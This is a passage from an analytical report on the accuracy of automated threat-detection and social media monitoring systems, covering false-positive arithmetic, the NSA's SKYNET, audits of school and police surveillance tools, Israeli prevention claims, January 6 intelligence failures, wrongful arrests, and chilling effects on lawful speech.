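A seller may propose passing each alert through another filter before a person sees it. In the city with ten attackers, a second filter with the same error rates would reduce 10,000 false alerts to 100, and a third would reduce them to one, provided their errors are unrelated.

The filters may well make some of the same mistakes. A threatening song lyric could cause a false alert in every program that sees only the text. Suppose 20 percent of the first filter's false alerts are like this and get past all the later filters, while each later filter passes 1 percent of the other false alerts.

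| | Attackers still flagged | False alerts, unrelated mistakes | Precision | False alerts, some shared mistakes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Second filter | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 2,080 | 0.39% |
| Third filter | 7.3 | 1 | 88% | 2,001 | 0.36% |

The chain works extremely well when the filters' mistakes are unrelated. When the filters share mistakes, the second one helps somewhat, but the third slightly lowers precision because it removes hardly any false alerts and misses almost one more attacker.

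*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Neither study tested threat detection, but a seller who offers a second language model as an independent check should have to measure the overlap by running the second filter on the first one's false alerts and counting how many it also flags.

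A second filter is likely to help more if it uses a different kind of information from the first. Tom Wallace, an analyst at a Washington think tank, gave Bialik a hypothetical case in which software produces 10,000 leads. An analyst's knowledge of the region halves the list, and aerial images and a tip from an ally reduce it to 500. Terrorists also communicate with each other, so links between flagged people might add evidence. But filters that use different data can still raise false alarms for the same reason, as when a festival triggers both a keyword alert and a crowd alert.

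Combining many weak signals can also produce false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system with 1,000 indicators, such as visits to particular places. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each indicator. The chance of matching all 15 indicators on a list chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion (a decillion is a 1 followed by 33 zeros). But an innocent person matches five of the 1,000 on average, and if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 or more, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. If the indicators tend to occur together, it will flag even more.

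This kind of rule falsely flags people in heavily watched groups most often. In another of Pollanen's examples, a system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 indicators. Two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents. Residents of the first have a 0.5 percent chance of matching each indicator, while residents of the second have a 2 percent chance because the authorities collect more data there. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second, so quadrupling the chance of matching each indicator produces about 23 times as many false alerts.

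### The cost of a missed attack

Some defenders of these systems accept that most alerts will be false but argue that this doesn't matter, because a wasted check takes a few minutes, whereas a missed attack can kill many people. Doctors accept poor precision in some screening tests for the same reason. *Dataveillance and the False-Positive Paradox* (2018) treats this trade-off as a formal problem, in which an agency decides how many terrorists it wants to catch and then looks for the cheapest system that would catch that many.

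The argument is stronger than critics sometimes admit. In the city with ten attackers, checking all 10,009 alerts for ten minutes each would take about 209 eight-hour shifts. If the checks prevented nine attacks, almost any city would consider them well worth the time.

The calculation omits the chance that a check stops the attack. A check is worth making if its cost is lower than precision × the harm of an attack × the chance that the check prevents it. Suppose an attack causes 10 million dollars of harm and precision is 0.09 percent. If checking a real attacker has a 50 percent chance of preventing the attack, the city can justify spending 4,500 dollars on each alert. If the chance is only 1 percent, because officers read a few posts and close the file, it can justify 90 dollars. That amount also has to cover the harm to innocent people, which is small if an officer only reads a public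 post and much larger if police raid a home. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar point about fraud, where calling a customer back before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls.

Schneier used credit cards to show when such a trade-off works. About 1 percent of American cards were stolen and misused each year, thieves bought similar things, and a false alarm required only a phone call. None of these conditions holds for terrorism. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same comparison when he told Bialik that a handbag catalogue can be profitable even if 95 percent of the recipients are not interested.

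If the harm of an attack is high enough, the formula can justify checking almost anyone. In the Brennan Center's *Chasing Ghosts Interview Transcript*, the political scientist John Mueller recounts that after the attacks of September 2001, the FBI's director ordered agents to follow up every terrorism lead, including the worthless ones they would previously have dropped. A police force has a limited number of officers, so each check takes time from other work that might prevent an attack. Schneier asked Bialik whether such a system was the best use of the money. Peter Thall, a biostatistician who agreed that there would be many false positives, asked in reply what alternative the critics would suggest.

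### SKYNET and its seven examples

The US National Security Agency's SKYNET is a rare case where an agency's own figures became public. The agency used it to look for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders by comparing how people in Pakistan travelled and used their phones. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides, one of which is dated June 2012.

The developers had seven known examples of couriers, each a pair of phone number and SIM identity. For each pair, they trained the software on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, then checked whether it could find the one left out. They measured false alarms on 100,000 random phones, which they assumed belonged to innocent people. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the software flagged 0.18 percent of these phones. After the developers added training examples from intelligence reports that mentioned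 couriers, the figure fell to 0.008 percent.

The agency then ran the software on about 55 million phones. A false-positive rate of 0.18 percent would produce 99,000 false alerts, and a rate of 0.008 percent would produce 4,400. The lower rate corresponds to only about eight false alerts among the 100,000 test phones, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 1,900 to 8,700.

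In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model, and that the assessment would be worthless if the agency had used the same records for both. The slides show that the developers held back each courier, so the second criticism doesn't apply to the recall figure, but they don't make clear whether the random phones in the test were also in the training data. SC Magazine reports that Ball considered the learning method good but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative.

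Having so few examples is a serious problem even with careful testing. If the software had found four of the seven couriers, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall would be about 18 to 90 percent. The seven may have belonged to connected groups with similar habits, which would make a missing member easier to find than a courier from elsewhere. They may also have been fewer than seven people, since one person can use several phones.

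Of the 500 phones with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, far more than in a random selection. The developers took this as a sign that they were on the right track. But we can't tell from this how many of the other 479 belonged to couriers, and people under surveillance aren't necessarily couriers. Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score had a number that the agency thought belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well have phone records like a courier's.

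The slides do not establish that SKYNET led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes, although some press coverage suggested it did. Popular Science acknowledged that outsiders didn't know how the agency used the results, and Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed the reports.

### What a test without false alarms proves

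Software that a seller reports flagged none of 1,000 harmless posts may still raise false alarms. A program that wrongly flags one harmless post in 500 would get the same result about 14 percent of the time.

To find the highest false-positive rate that remains plausible, take the rate p at which n harmless cases would produce no false alarm only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

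If a system raises no false alarms in a test on 1,000 harmless posts, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a city with 5 million posts a day could still face 15,000 false alerts daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, or about 474,000 if one occurs. The cases must also be reasonably independent, so 300,000 posts by 500 people would not be enough.

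Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports his October 2026 audit of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for platforms with young users. The test covered bullying and five kinds of fraud and gambling harm, so it did not directly measure how well the service detects threats of violence. It used 2,332 invented messages and conversations in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. Most of the harmless ones closely resembled harmful ones, such as a bank's legitimate warning about scams.

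In English, the service caught 88.6 percent of the harmful cases and flagged 1.3 percent of the harmless ones. Tuzhykov calculated that if 1 percent of real messages were harmful, between 18 and 36 percent of flags would be correct in the three categories that had any false flags. If a threat occurred once in 100,000 posts, the overall English rates would make about one alert in 1,500 correct. The service would probably do better on everyday posts, since it flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages in the test, but 99 messages are far too few to show how much better.

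The other three categories had no false flags in 115 to 118 harmless English cases each. Tuzhykov gives an upper limit of 3.2 percent for their false-flag rate. At that rate, only about one flag in five would be correct. The 3/n rule would give a limit of about 2.6 percent. His is higher because he used the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent Wilson interval, which leaves 2.5 percent of the error probability on each side, instead of a one-sided limit. In the audit, 3.2 percent of cases also received a different decision in at least one of three identical runs, but this figure is unrelated to the upper limit.

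Language models wrote all the test messages, and this seems to have affected the results. Recall was 93.6 percent on harmful cases written by Claude across all languages, but 67.9 percent on a small English control set written by Qwen, which wrote none of the main test material. The service caught only 63.6 percent of third-party reports about ongoing harm, although Tuzhykov sent them without using its settings for such reports. In the gambling category, the AUC was a perfect 1.000, but the service missed 14.4 percent of harmful cases because of how it turned scores into actions.

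A company hired by the vendor commissioned and paid for the audit. Tuzhykov reports that the vendor could correct factual errors but had no editorial control. He advises platforms to measure false positives on their own traffic.

### Designing a trial

A city can apply that advice by running the software on several weeks of its own ordinary posts, in which real threats are as rare as they are in daily life. If a trial uses equal numbers of threats and harmless posts, the tester must recalculate precision for the real base rate. Since nobody knows that rate exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. For example, with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, precision is 47.6 percent if one post in 100 is a real threat, but 8.3 percent if one in 1,000 is.

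The test posts should be newer than anything in the training data. Slang, targets and events change, and a random split of old posts can put posts from the same week, or even the same conversation, in both the training data and the test. Wong's classifier, for example, scored well on old tweets but then found no hate speech in new ones. The tester should also record the software's version with every alert, because an update during the trial can change the results.

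The software should also be compared with a simpler method. For crime in a district, this could be a hot-spot map. For dangerous accounts, it could be a short keyword list or the accounts that people report most often. Each method should issue the same number of alerts, so that none finds more cases simply by flagging more people. If the simpler method finds as many real cases, the city has no reason to pay for the software.

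Once the city has set its rules for what counts as a correct alert, the software should send each new alert to an outside party immediately, as EMBERS did. Otherwise someone can search hundreds of vague alerts after an attack and find one that seems to fit.

Police action makes alerts harder to score. If officers visit someone because of an alert and no attack follows, the alert may have been false or the visit may have prevented the attack. A silent trial, in which officers never see the alerts, avoids this problem, but few cities would ignore a credible threat. A workable compromise is to let a small team act on alerts that describe an immediate danger, record its reasons beforehand, and score those cases separately.

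The hardest part is finding the threats that the software missed. In the city with ten attackers, the software misses one, who is among about 990,000 unflagged accounts, so a random check of 10,000 of those accounts would have about a 1 percent chance of including him. A better method is to wait a year, list every attack, foiled plot and relevant criminal charge from records that don't depend on the software, and check whether it had flagged the people involved. Reviewing a sample of cases just below the threshold can also reveal threats that the software narrowly missed.

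A single city will have too few attackers to confirm a recall of 90 percent. If the software flagged nine of ten attackers, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall would run from about 55 to almost 100 percent. The tester could use a more common offence, such as threats that led to a conviction, but software that does well on those may do worse at detecting people who hide their plans.

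## Examining the record of systems in use

Authorities that use these systems seldom publish how often their alerts were right, so most of the available counts come from outsiders. Eledroos and Crockford (2018) reviewed alerts that the Boston police released to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts. The Dallas Morning News' *Colleges spend thousands on AI to prevent suicides and shootings* examines Social Sentinel, a service that scanned public posts for schools and colleges. The Associated Press' *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) investigates Gaggle, which scans what pupils write on school accounts. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced one official review, *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (DHS OIG, 2017).

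| System and period | Alerts | Found valid | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of immigration applicants, US, from December 2015 | Redacted | Unknown, because the pilots had no definition of success | DHS OIG |
| Geofeedia, Boston police, 2014 to 2016 | About 1,900 | None linked to terrorism or other violence | Eledroos and Crockford, for the ACLU |
| Social Sentinel, four colleges, November 2015 to March 2019 | Over 4,200 | None seemed to contain an imminent, serious threat | The Dallas Morning News |
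| Gaggle, schools in Lawrence, Kansas, ten months | Over 1,200 | Just over a third | School officials, with analysis by the Associated Press |
| Gaggle, schools in Polk County, Florida, four years | Nearly 500 | Not published | Nobody, as far as the public record goes |

None of these counts includes threats that the software missed, so they offer no estimate of recall.

### The immigration pilots

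After the December 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, 25 senators asked DHS to check visa applicants' social media for links to terrorism. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides on refugee status and residence, began one pilot that month and another in April 2016.

In the second pilot, applicants volunteered their user names, and staff looked for their accounts by hand and with a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The accounts the tool found did not always belong to the applicants, and officers had to check the results themselves. USCIS concluded that manual review was better at identifying accounts and that the tool was not a viable option. Matching accounts to people comes before any judgement about danger, and it should be much harder for a city monitoring strangers, because the city has no list of user names.

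USCIS had never decided what share of correct matches would count as success. It also hadn't defined a good result for the first pilot, in which the applicants turned out to have little presence on the platforms searched. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) started its own pilot in August 2016 and listed things to measure, but had no plan for using the measurements to judge the programme. Meanwhile, DHS was designing a department-wide scheme based on these tests.

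DHS accepted the inspector general's recommendation to set measurable goals. Its intelligence office also said that no one in government or industry could screen social media on a large scale when the work began. That is a fair reason not to judge current software by the 2016 results, but it doesn't excuse running a pilot without criteria for success. In *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Inserra (2017) expected such screening to be of little value and to take resources from better counterterrorism work. DHS continued anyway, and by December 2026 two ICE units were monitoring public posts, according to *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026).

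### Boston's search terms

The Boston police tried Geofeedia for two weeks each in January and November 2014, then paid $26,698 for access from January 2015 to May 2016. About 15 employees could use it, mostly analysts at the regional intelligence centre. They entered keywords, and the software emailed them when a local post matched.

About 67 percent of the alerts came from a category the police labelled "Islamic Extremist Terminology". The category included "ISIS", but also "ummah", an Arabic word for community, and "al Sham", which roughly means Greater Syria. One alert was about a post asking Muslims to join the annual Walk for Hunger. The posts that mentioned ISIS were jokes or comments on the news. The police also tracked "#muslimlivesmatter", and during the November 2014 trial they searched for "protest", "Ferguson" and "#blacklivesmatter". They collected a Facebook post by Tito Jackson,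 a city councillor, about racial inequality in that search.

The police chose their terms by referring to samples that Geofeedia had supplied. A term that extremists use often can be a very poor clue in a city where ordinary Muslims use it far more, as with the words in the jihadist tweets that De Smedt and colleagues studied.

The ACLU campaigns against this kind of surveillance, and an alert email would not record what an officer did next, so the documents can't prove that no alert ever helped an investigation. The ACLU of Massachusetts has published data from the alerts, which lets readers check the interpretation. According to The Express Tribune, the police replied that analysts had vetted the alerts and discarded those that raised no public safety issue. Such vetting would reduce the harm to the people whose posts the police collected, but it wouldn't make the alerts more useful.

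### Social Sentinel and the colleges

Two former university police chiefs launched Social Sentinel in 2015. The company said it compared more than a billion posts a day with its "language of harm". The results that colleges received included a post about a spear fishing gun as a tournament prize, a pop lyric about shooting stars and a joke about Hamburger Helper.

The Dallas Morning News requested alerts from dozens of public colleges, but only four supplied the text of the posts. The newspaper analyzed all 4,200 posts it obtained. A few may have been real threats, because a reader can't always tell from a post whether its author was dangerous. If none was a real threat and the posts were a fair sample, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit for precision at about 0.07 percent, or one correct alert in 1,400.

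Staff who used the service gave similar estimates. The police chief at the University of North Texas, who defended the system, thought that 99.9 percent of the alerts needed no action. An administrator at North Carolina A&T put false alarms at 90 percent. The Pulitzer Center, which supported the reporting, writes that some officials estimated a "false positive rate" close to 99 percent. The officials evidently meant the share of alerts that were wrong, since they could not have known how many harmless posts the software had scanned.

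The company told clients in January 2019 that it had cut irrelevant alerts by 90 percent. Even if it had, useless alerts could still have far outnumbered useful ones. If one alert in 1,000 was useful, removing 90 percent of the other 999 would leave about 100 useless alerts for each useful one.

Many colleges stopped reading their alerts. Kennesaw State University opened only 34 percent of those it received from April to September 2020. A former employee told the newspaper that unread alerts were so common that workers deleted the most irrelevant ones each day without the schools noticing. If the software flagged 90 percent of real threats and staff opened 34 percent of alerts at random, they would see about 31 percent of the threats. A city that tests only the software will miss this loss, which grows as useless alerts lead staff to ignore the rest.

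Navigate360, which bought the company in 2020, called many of the newspaper's findings inaccurate or speculative, and significantly outdated. Its chief executive said the company preferred to err on the side of caution, and that its alerts had led police and school staff to children who were about to kill themselves. When the reporters asked for an example on a college campus, he gave none. The newspaper also asked 38 colleges, and none could name a student whose life the service had saved.

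A former police chief at Florida State University credited the service with saving a student who posted a cry for help. He also produced marketing material for the company while he was chief, and the university would not discuss the incident. Gulf Coast State College believed it had prevented a suicide in another state, but it had only passed information to a sheriff and never learned the outcome. The alerts may have saved lives, but neither college has shown this.

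### Gaggle in Lawrence and Polk County

School officials in Lawrence dismissed almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts as nonissues. That implies a precision of about one-third, which is hundreds of times higher than the best estimate for Social Sentinel's alerts. The main reason is probably that Gaggle looks for much more common problems, including self-harm and nudity, among pupils whose names and schools are already known. A city searching strangers' posts for planned attacks would probably achieve much lower precision.

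Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle also flagged a photography class's pictures for nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts. Students who had kept copies showed that the pictures were harmless. Another student said the software flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health". The district later changed its settings to reduce such errors, so the software may have been more accurate afterwards than the ten-month count suggests.

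School officials say that Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means between 24 and 100, and all of them fell within the same ten months, they made up 2 to 8 percent of the alerts. Detecting them was a serious benefit if the officials judged the threats correctly, but the public can't check those judgements, and the count doesn't separate suicide from violence.

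The Lawrence Journal-World reported nearly 190 alerts in the first weeks of Lawrence Public Schools' use of Gaggle, many of them outside school hours, and the superintendent acknowledged that training had been insufficient. The district has since replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods without a school board vote, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Students allege continued unconstitutional AI digital monitoring*. When a local newspaper asked for records about monitoring, the district quoted nearly $13,000, and later almost $1,500 for a much narrower request, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment*. A city could avoid such disputes by requiring regular publication of alert counts in the contract.

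In Polk County, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a Florida law on mental health emergencies. This figure measures how often the authorities acted. Some of the 72 children may have been in no danger, so counting every intervention as a success could make the system look more useful than it is.

### Israel's claims of prevented attacks

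Israeli officials make far larger claims. In September 2015 a wave of stabbings, shootings and car-rammings began, mostly by Palestinians acting alone. AURDIP's *The Facebook arrests*, a repost of a 2017 investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, describes the early-warning system that Israel built in response. Intelligence officers drew up three or four profiles of the early attackers from their ages, home districts, personal troubles, posts and other intelligence. The system flagged people who resembled the profiles, and analysts met almost daily to decide what to do about them.

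Besides reading public posts, the security services broke into messaging apps and took account of relatives' involvement in earlier attacks. Even if the whole system worked, a city that can read only public posts would have only a small part of it.

News reports of the published totals differ on what officials were counting. In June 2017 Nadav Argaman, the head of the Shin Bet security agency, spoke at a conference in Tel Aviv. The Algemeiner's *Shin Bet Chief* (2017) reported that Israel had prevented about 2,000 attacks since the start of 2016. The Jerusalem Post's *'Over 2000 potential attackers identified' says Shin Bet chief* reported from the same speech that the services had identified more than 2,000 would-be attackers, which is a much weaker claim.

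The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet head* reports 1,100 potential lone attacks in 2017, while The Algemeiner's *Israel's Deceptive Quiet* reports 1,400 suspected lone attackers that year. In June 2018, Gilad Erdan, Israel's public security minister, claimed just over 200 foiled attacks, according to *Israeli authorities foil Palestinian attacks through social media monitoring* (2018). His figure covered people who he said had confessed to planning an attack.

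Haaretz's numbers allow a rough check on the larger claims. The system identified some 2,200 Palestinians in a little over a year. Israel arrested about 400 of them, and the Palestinian Authority arrested and warned about 400 more, which leaves some 1,400 whom neither side is known to have arrested. From April 2016, Israel's foreign ministry recorded fewer than 20 attempted attacks a month, or under 240 a year. Even if a different person from this group had carried out each of those attempts, more than four in five of the 1,400 would not have attacked anyone. The security services may have deterred some of them by other means, such as a talk with their parents, but it is hard to believe that most of the 2,200 were about to attack. October 2015, the worst month of the wave, had 80 attempts, and a year at that rate would have produced only 960.

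Yisrael Katz, then the intelligence minister, cited the fall in attacks as evidence that Israel had arrested the right people. "Arrests were made, terror attacks went down, that means these are the folks," he told Haaretz. Erdan's ministry counted 170 serious attacks in 2016, 90 in 2017 and 25 in 2018 up to June. The system may have contributed to this decline, but Israel introduced it during an exceptional wave of violence that might have subsided anyway. In the same period, Israel also had violent posts removed, detained many people for other reasons and had help from the Palestinian security forces. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these causes.

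One case is more persuasive. In March 2016 border police stopped a taxi carrying a 17-year-old girl towards Tapuah Junction, where there had been many earlier attacks, and found a knife on her. An Israeli officer said the system had flagged her because of signs that she was having trouble with her parents and might be depressed. The knife and her destination suggest the alert was justified, though the officer did not attribute the alert to anything she had posted.

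Convictions support the forecasts less than they appear to. Maurice Hirsch, formerly the chief military prosecutor in the West Bank, told Haaretz that prosecutors usually charged suspected future attackers with incitement if they had enough evidence. A conviction for incitement establishes that someone wrote or shared a post, but it doesn't test the forecast that the person would attack. The confessions that Erdan cited are more direct evidence of intent, but Hanan Ashrawi, a senior Palestinian official, replied that pressure can make anyone confess.

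Israel has not said how many people it wrongly suspected. Erdan's office said the authorities quickly release them. Su'ad Zariqat, from near Hebron, spent two successive four-month terms in detention without trial. She says her interrogators showed her a Facebook post with a photograph of her husband, who had died in a road accident, and asked about a word related to "martyr". Most of the evidence in such cases is secret, so an outsider can't tell whether the authorities had other evidence against her. Katz accepted that the arrests might include "borderline cases", people who had not yet decided to attack.

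### Checking a claim of prevention

When an attack is prevented, there is no event to compare with the forecast. The nearest substitute is evidence of preparation that exists independently of the alert, such as a weapon, a map of the target or messages to an accomplice. An auditor should also check whether the alert came before other warnings. If a relative had already called the police, an alert about the same person adds little, however accurate it was.

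Much of the best evidence of prevention involves people who knew the attacker. The US Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) studied 67 plots against American schools that never became attacks, and found that schoolmates often noticed and reported the plans. Other leads come from ordinary investigation. The Moshe Dayan Center's *The Wave of Lone Wolf Attacks in Israel* describes how Israel arrested 18 members of an online community after seizing the phone of Ibrahim Matar, who had stabbed two policemen in Jerusalem. Some members had encouraged lone attacks, but it is unknown whether any of the 18 would have carried one out.

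An agency could make its claims easier to check by reporting separately how many people it flagged, visited, arrested and charged, and in how many cases it found a weapon or a specific plan. This would make clear that the Israeli figures of 2,200 and 200 measure different things. The agency could also check whether people who scored just below the threshold later carried out attacks. If hardly any did, the people just above it were probably not about to attack either.

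### Warnings before January 6

The authorities had found many posts about possible violence before supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, while Congress was confirming his election defeat. *Capitol Attack* (2023), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that all ten federal agencies it examined had identified potential threats of violence beforehand, and that two of them, the FBI and the Capitol Police, had identified credible threats. According to another GAO report, one agency received data from a social media platform on 24 December about a user who was threatening to kill politicians and coordinate armed forces on 6 January.

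DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis employed "collectors" to search public posts. DHS OIG's *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022) concluded that the office had found specific threats but issued no intelligence product about them before the attack on the Capitol. Collectors messaged each other about people planning to storm the building and target politicians, HSToday reports. The office's counterterrorism centre saw signs of possible violence and put them in a briefing for its own leaders. Another division considered at least three times whether to send a warning, but never sent one.

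CBS News reports two of the inspector general's explanations. The office had hired inexperienced collectors and failed to train them properly. The collectors were also hesitant to report real threats that winter because the office had drawn heavy criticism for its work during the previous summer's protests in Portland, Oregon, when staff gathered and circulated intelligence on American journalists.

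According to GAO findings quoted by Roll Call (2023), the FBI did not process some referrals from social media platforms according to its own rules, so it did not share critical information with all the agencies that needed it.

Seven agencies did issue warnings, producing 38 threat reports about the election period, 26 of them about events planned for 6 January. The FBI wrote one of the 26 and DHS wrote two. The DHS reports need not contradict the inspector general, who examined only one DHS office and asked about specific threats. People responsible for the Capitol could have acted on the information they had, and the chief of the Capitol Police later acknowledged "systemic deficiencies" in intelligence and security planning before the attack.

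Violent posts were common on platforms such as Parler, so the relevant ones look more distinctive in hindsight than they did at the time. But the date and place of this event were public, and agencies could decide how many officers to deploy without predicting which of thousands of angry users would turn violent. Software that found more posts would have added to the material agencies were already failing to process.

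A later audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that deficiencies in the intelligence office still made it harder for the office to warn decision makers about threats. The office had begun to draft new policies, revise its training and upgrade its technology, and the inspector general closed two of the four recommendations.

### When the authorities can't see the post or name its author

Monitoring failed at different points in other attacks. The school district in Uvalde, Texas, was among those that had adopted Social Sentinel since 2015. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at one of its schools. He had told people about his plans in private messages, which a service that scans public posts cannot access.

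In September 2025, a 16-year-old student at Evergreen High School in Colorado shot and wounded two others before killing himself. The FBI's Denver office said afterwards that it had opened an assessment in July of an account whose user was discussing a mass shooting, but had not managed to identify the user before the attack. Because the posts had already been found, a classifier with perfect recall would have changed nothing unless it had also helped to identify their author, for example by linking the account to others.

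Early warning failed in both the January 6 and Evergreen cases, but the spending needed to fix each problem is different. Officials in Washington needed people with the training and authority to pass warnings on, while the Denver investigators needed a way to connect an anonymous account to a school.

### From an alert to an arrest

The consequences of a false alarm depend mainly on what people do after the first alert, which is sometimes raised without software.

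| Person | Who or what noticed the post first | What software did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Chambers, England, 2010 | An airport manager searching Twitter | Nothing beyond the search | Conviction, overturned in 2012 |
| A Palestinian building worker, West Bank, 2017 | Not clear from press accounts | Facebook's software mistranslated his caption | Arrest, then release within hours |
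| Robbie Robinson, Arizona, 2018 | A member of the university's athletics staff | Social Sentinel flagged a later tweet | Nearly seven months in jail, then a guilty plea to lesser charges |
| A girl of 13, Tennessee, 2023 | Gaggle | Flagged a chat message | Arrest, a night in jail and house arrest |
| A teenage girl, Florida, before August 2025 | Snapchat's detection software | Flagged a joke about school shootings | Snapchat told the FBI, and police arrested her within hours |

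Chambers was due to fly from Robin Hood Airport in Doncaster when snow closed it. He joked on Twitter that he would blow the place "sky high" if it didn't reopen in time. According to the High Court's judgment in *Chambers v DPP* (2012), an airport manager came across the tweet five days later, and his superior graded it as not credible. The airport's practice was to report even threats it considered not credible to the police, who arrested Chambers at work. An officer then recorded that there was no evidence of anything more than a foolish joke. Magistrates convicted Chambers even though the manager's superior and the officer had both read the message correctly, and he lost his job.

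A similar rule applied in Tennessee, where a state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Friends had teased the girl about her tan and called her Mexican, and when one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Her mother calls the comment wrong and stupid but says the context showed it was no threat. That context was in the same chat, so a reader could have seen it in a minute, but police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. The court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

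Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had misused a product meant for early intervention, and that he wished staff had treated the message as a teachable moment. He has a point, since the arrest was a human decision. But a seller who knows that the law turns an alert into a police matter shares responsibility for the police response with the buyer.

A translation error turned a Palestinian worker's "good morning" into "attack them." Haaretz reported that he had written it under a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer. Attackers had used vehicles before, so the photograph may have made the wrong translation more convincing. An Arabic speaker could have caught the error in a few seconds.

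Robinson's case is harder to classify. He had quit the Arizona State football team while depressed and was posting about it when the staff member reported him. The university police then entered his details into Social Sentinel, which soon flagged a tweet about having tried to get a gun to shoot up the stadium. Checking one reported person is a far better use of such software than scanning everyone, and the police had good reason to find him quickly. More than 60 officers surrounded the apartment where he was staying. He surrendered after two hours, and the police never found a gun. He says he was describing past suicidal thoughts and the police misread him, partly because he is Black. A mental health team might have learned this with much less risk, although few police chiefs would send one alone after reading that tweet.

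Reviewers may also give the software's score too much weight. Wall (2021), who worked for the data-analysis company Giant Oak, warns in *The Robots Will Not Save Us* that police do not normally receive training in how to read confidence scores, which raises the risk that they will act on false alarms. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, the company Intrado sold police a program called Beware that gave residents and their homes threat levels of green, yellow or red. When Clinton Olivier, a city councillor in Fresno, California, asked about his own rating, he learned that he was green but his house was yellow. An officer arriving at the door could not have known from the colour why the house had that rating.

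Even when reviewers quickly and correctly dismiss a false alarm, their decision may not reach the officers responding to it. In October 2025 a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County flagged a bag of crisps as a gun with 90 percent confidence. Staff cancelled the alert within two minutes. *AI mistook a Doritos bag for a gun* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that at least six police cars still came, and that officers handcuffed and searched teenagers at gunpoint. Four current and former students sued in November 2026 and asked the court to bar the system until procedures exist to stop a cancelled alert from bringing armed police. Social media monitoring could fail in the same way if a control room dismisses a post when a patrol is already on its way, so a city should test whether cancellations reach officers as well as testing the alerts.

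A person may remain under suspicion after everyone involved has recognised the mistake. Chambers waited more than two years for the High Court to clear him, and Robinson's plea left him with a felony conviction. In Boston, Eledroos and Crockford could not establish whether the police had kept the posts or passed them to other agencies, but the department's policy allowed it to share such information even when it was unrelated to a crime. Any alert it shared could have stayed in another agency's files after the department deleted its own copy.

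## Measuring the effect on lawful speech

Paul Chambers lost his job over a joke about an airport, and people who read about his case had a reason to keep similar jokes to themselves. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they fear being watched or punished. It can affect many people who never appear in an alert, but it is hard to measure because nobody records the posts that people decide not to write.

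### Why people might hold back

The oldest explanation is fear of punishment. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) traces it to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued in 1978 that people avoid lawful acts because they fear prosecution and don't trust the legal system to clear them. If this is right, the drummer from the street festival will stop joking about setting squares on fire but keep criticising the mayor, and a clear promise that police will ignore jokes should reassure him.

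A second explanation is the wish to conform. In his book *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2025) argues that people who feel watched move towards what they think their group expects, often without noticing. If so, the drummer would go quiet about whatever he believes his neighbours dislike, even if it carries no legal risk. People who think they are in the majority would carry on as before or speak up more.

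Uncertainty about what is watched could also silence people. Another legal scholar, Daniel Solove, emphasised risks other than prosecution, such as being labelled a deviant or having personal data leaked. If the drummer doesn't know which words the software looks for or who will see the results, he may avoid mentioning the festival at all. Publishing the rules should help if he believes them.

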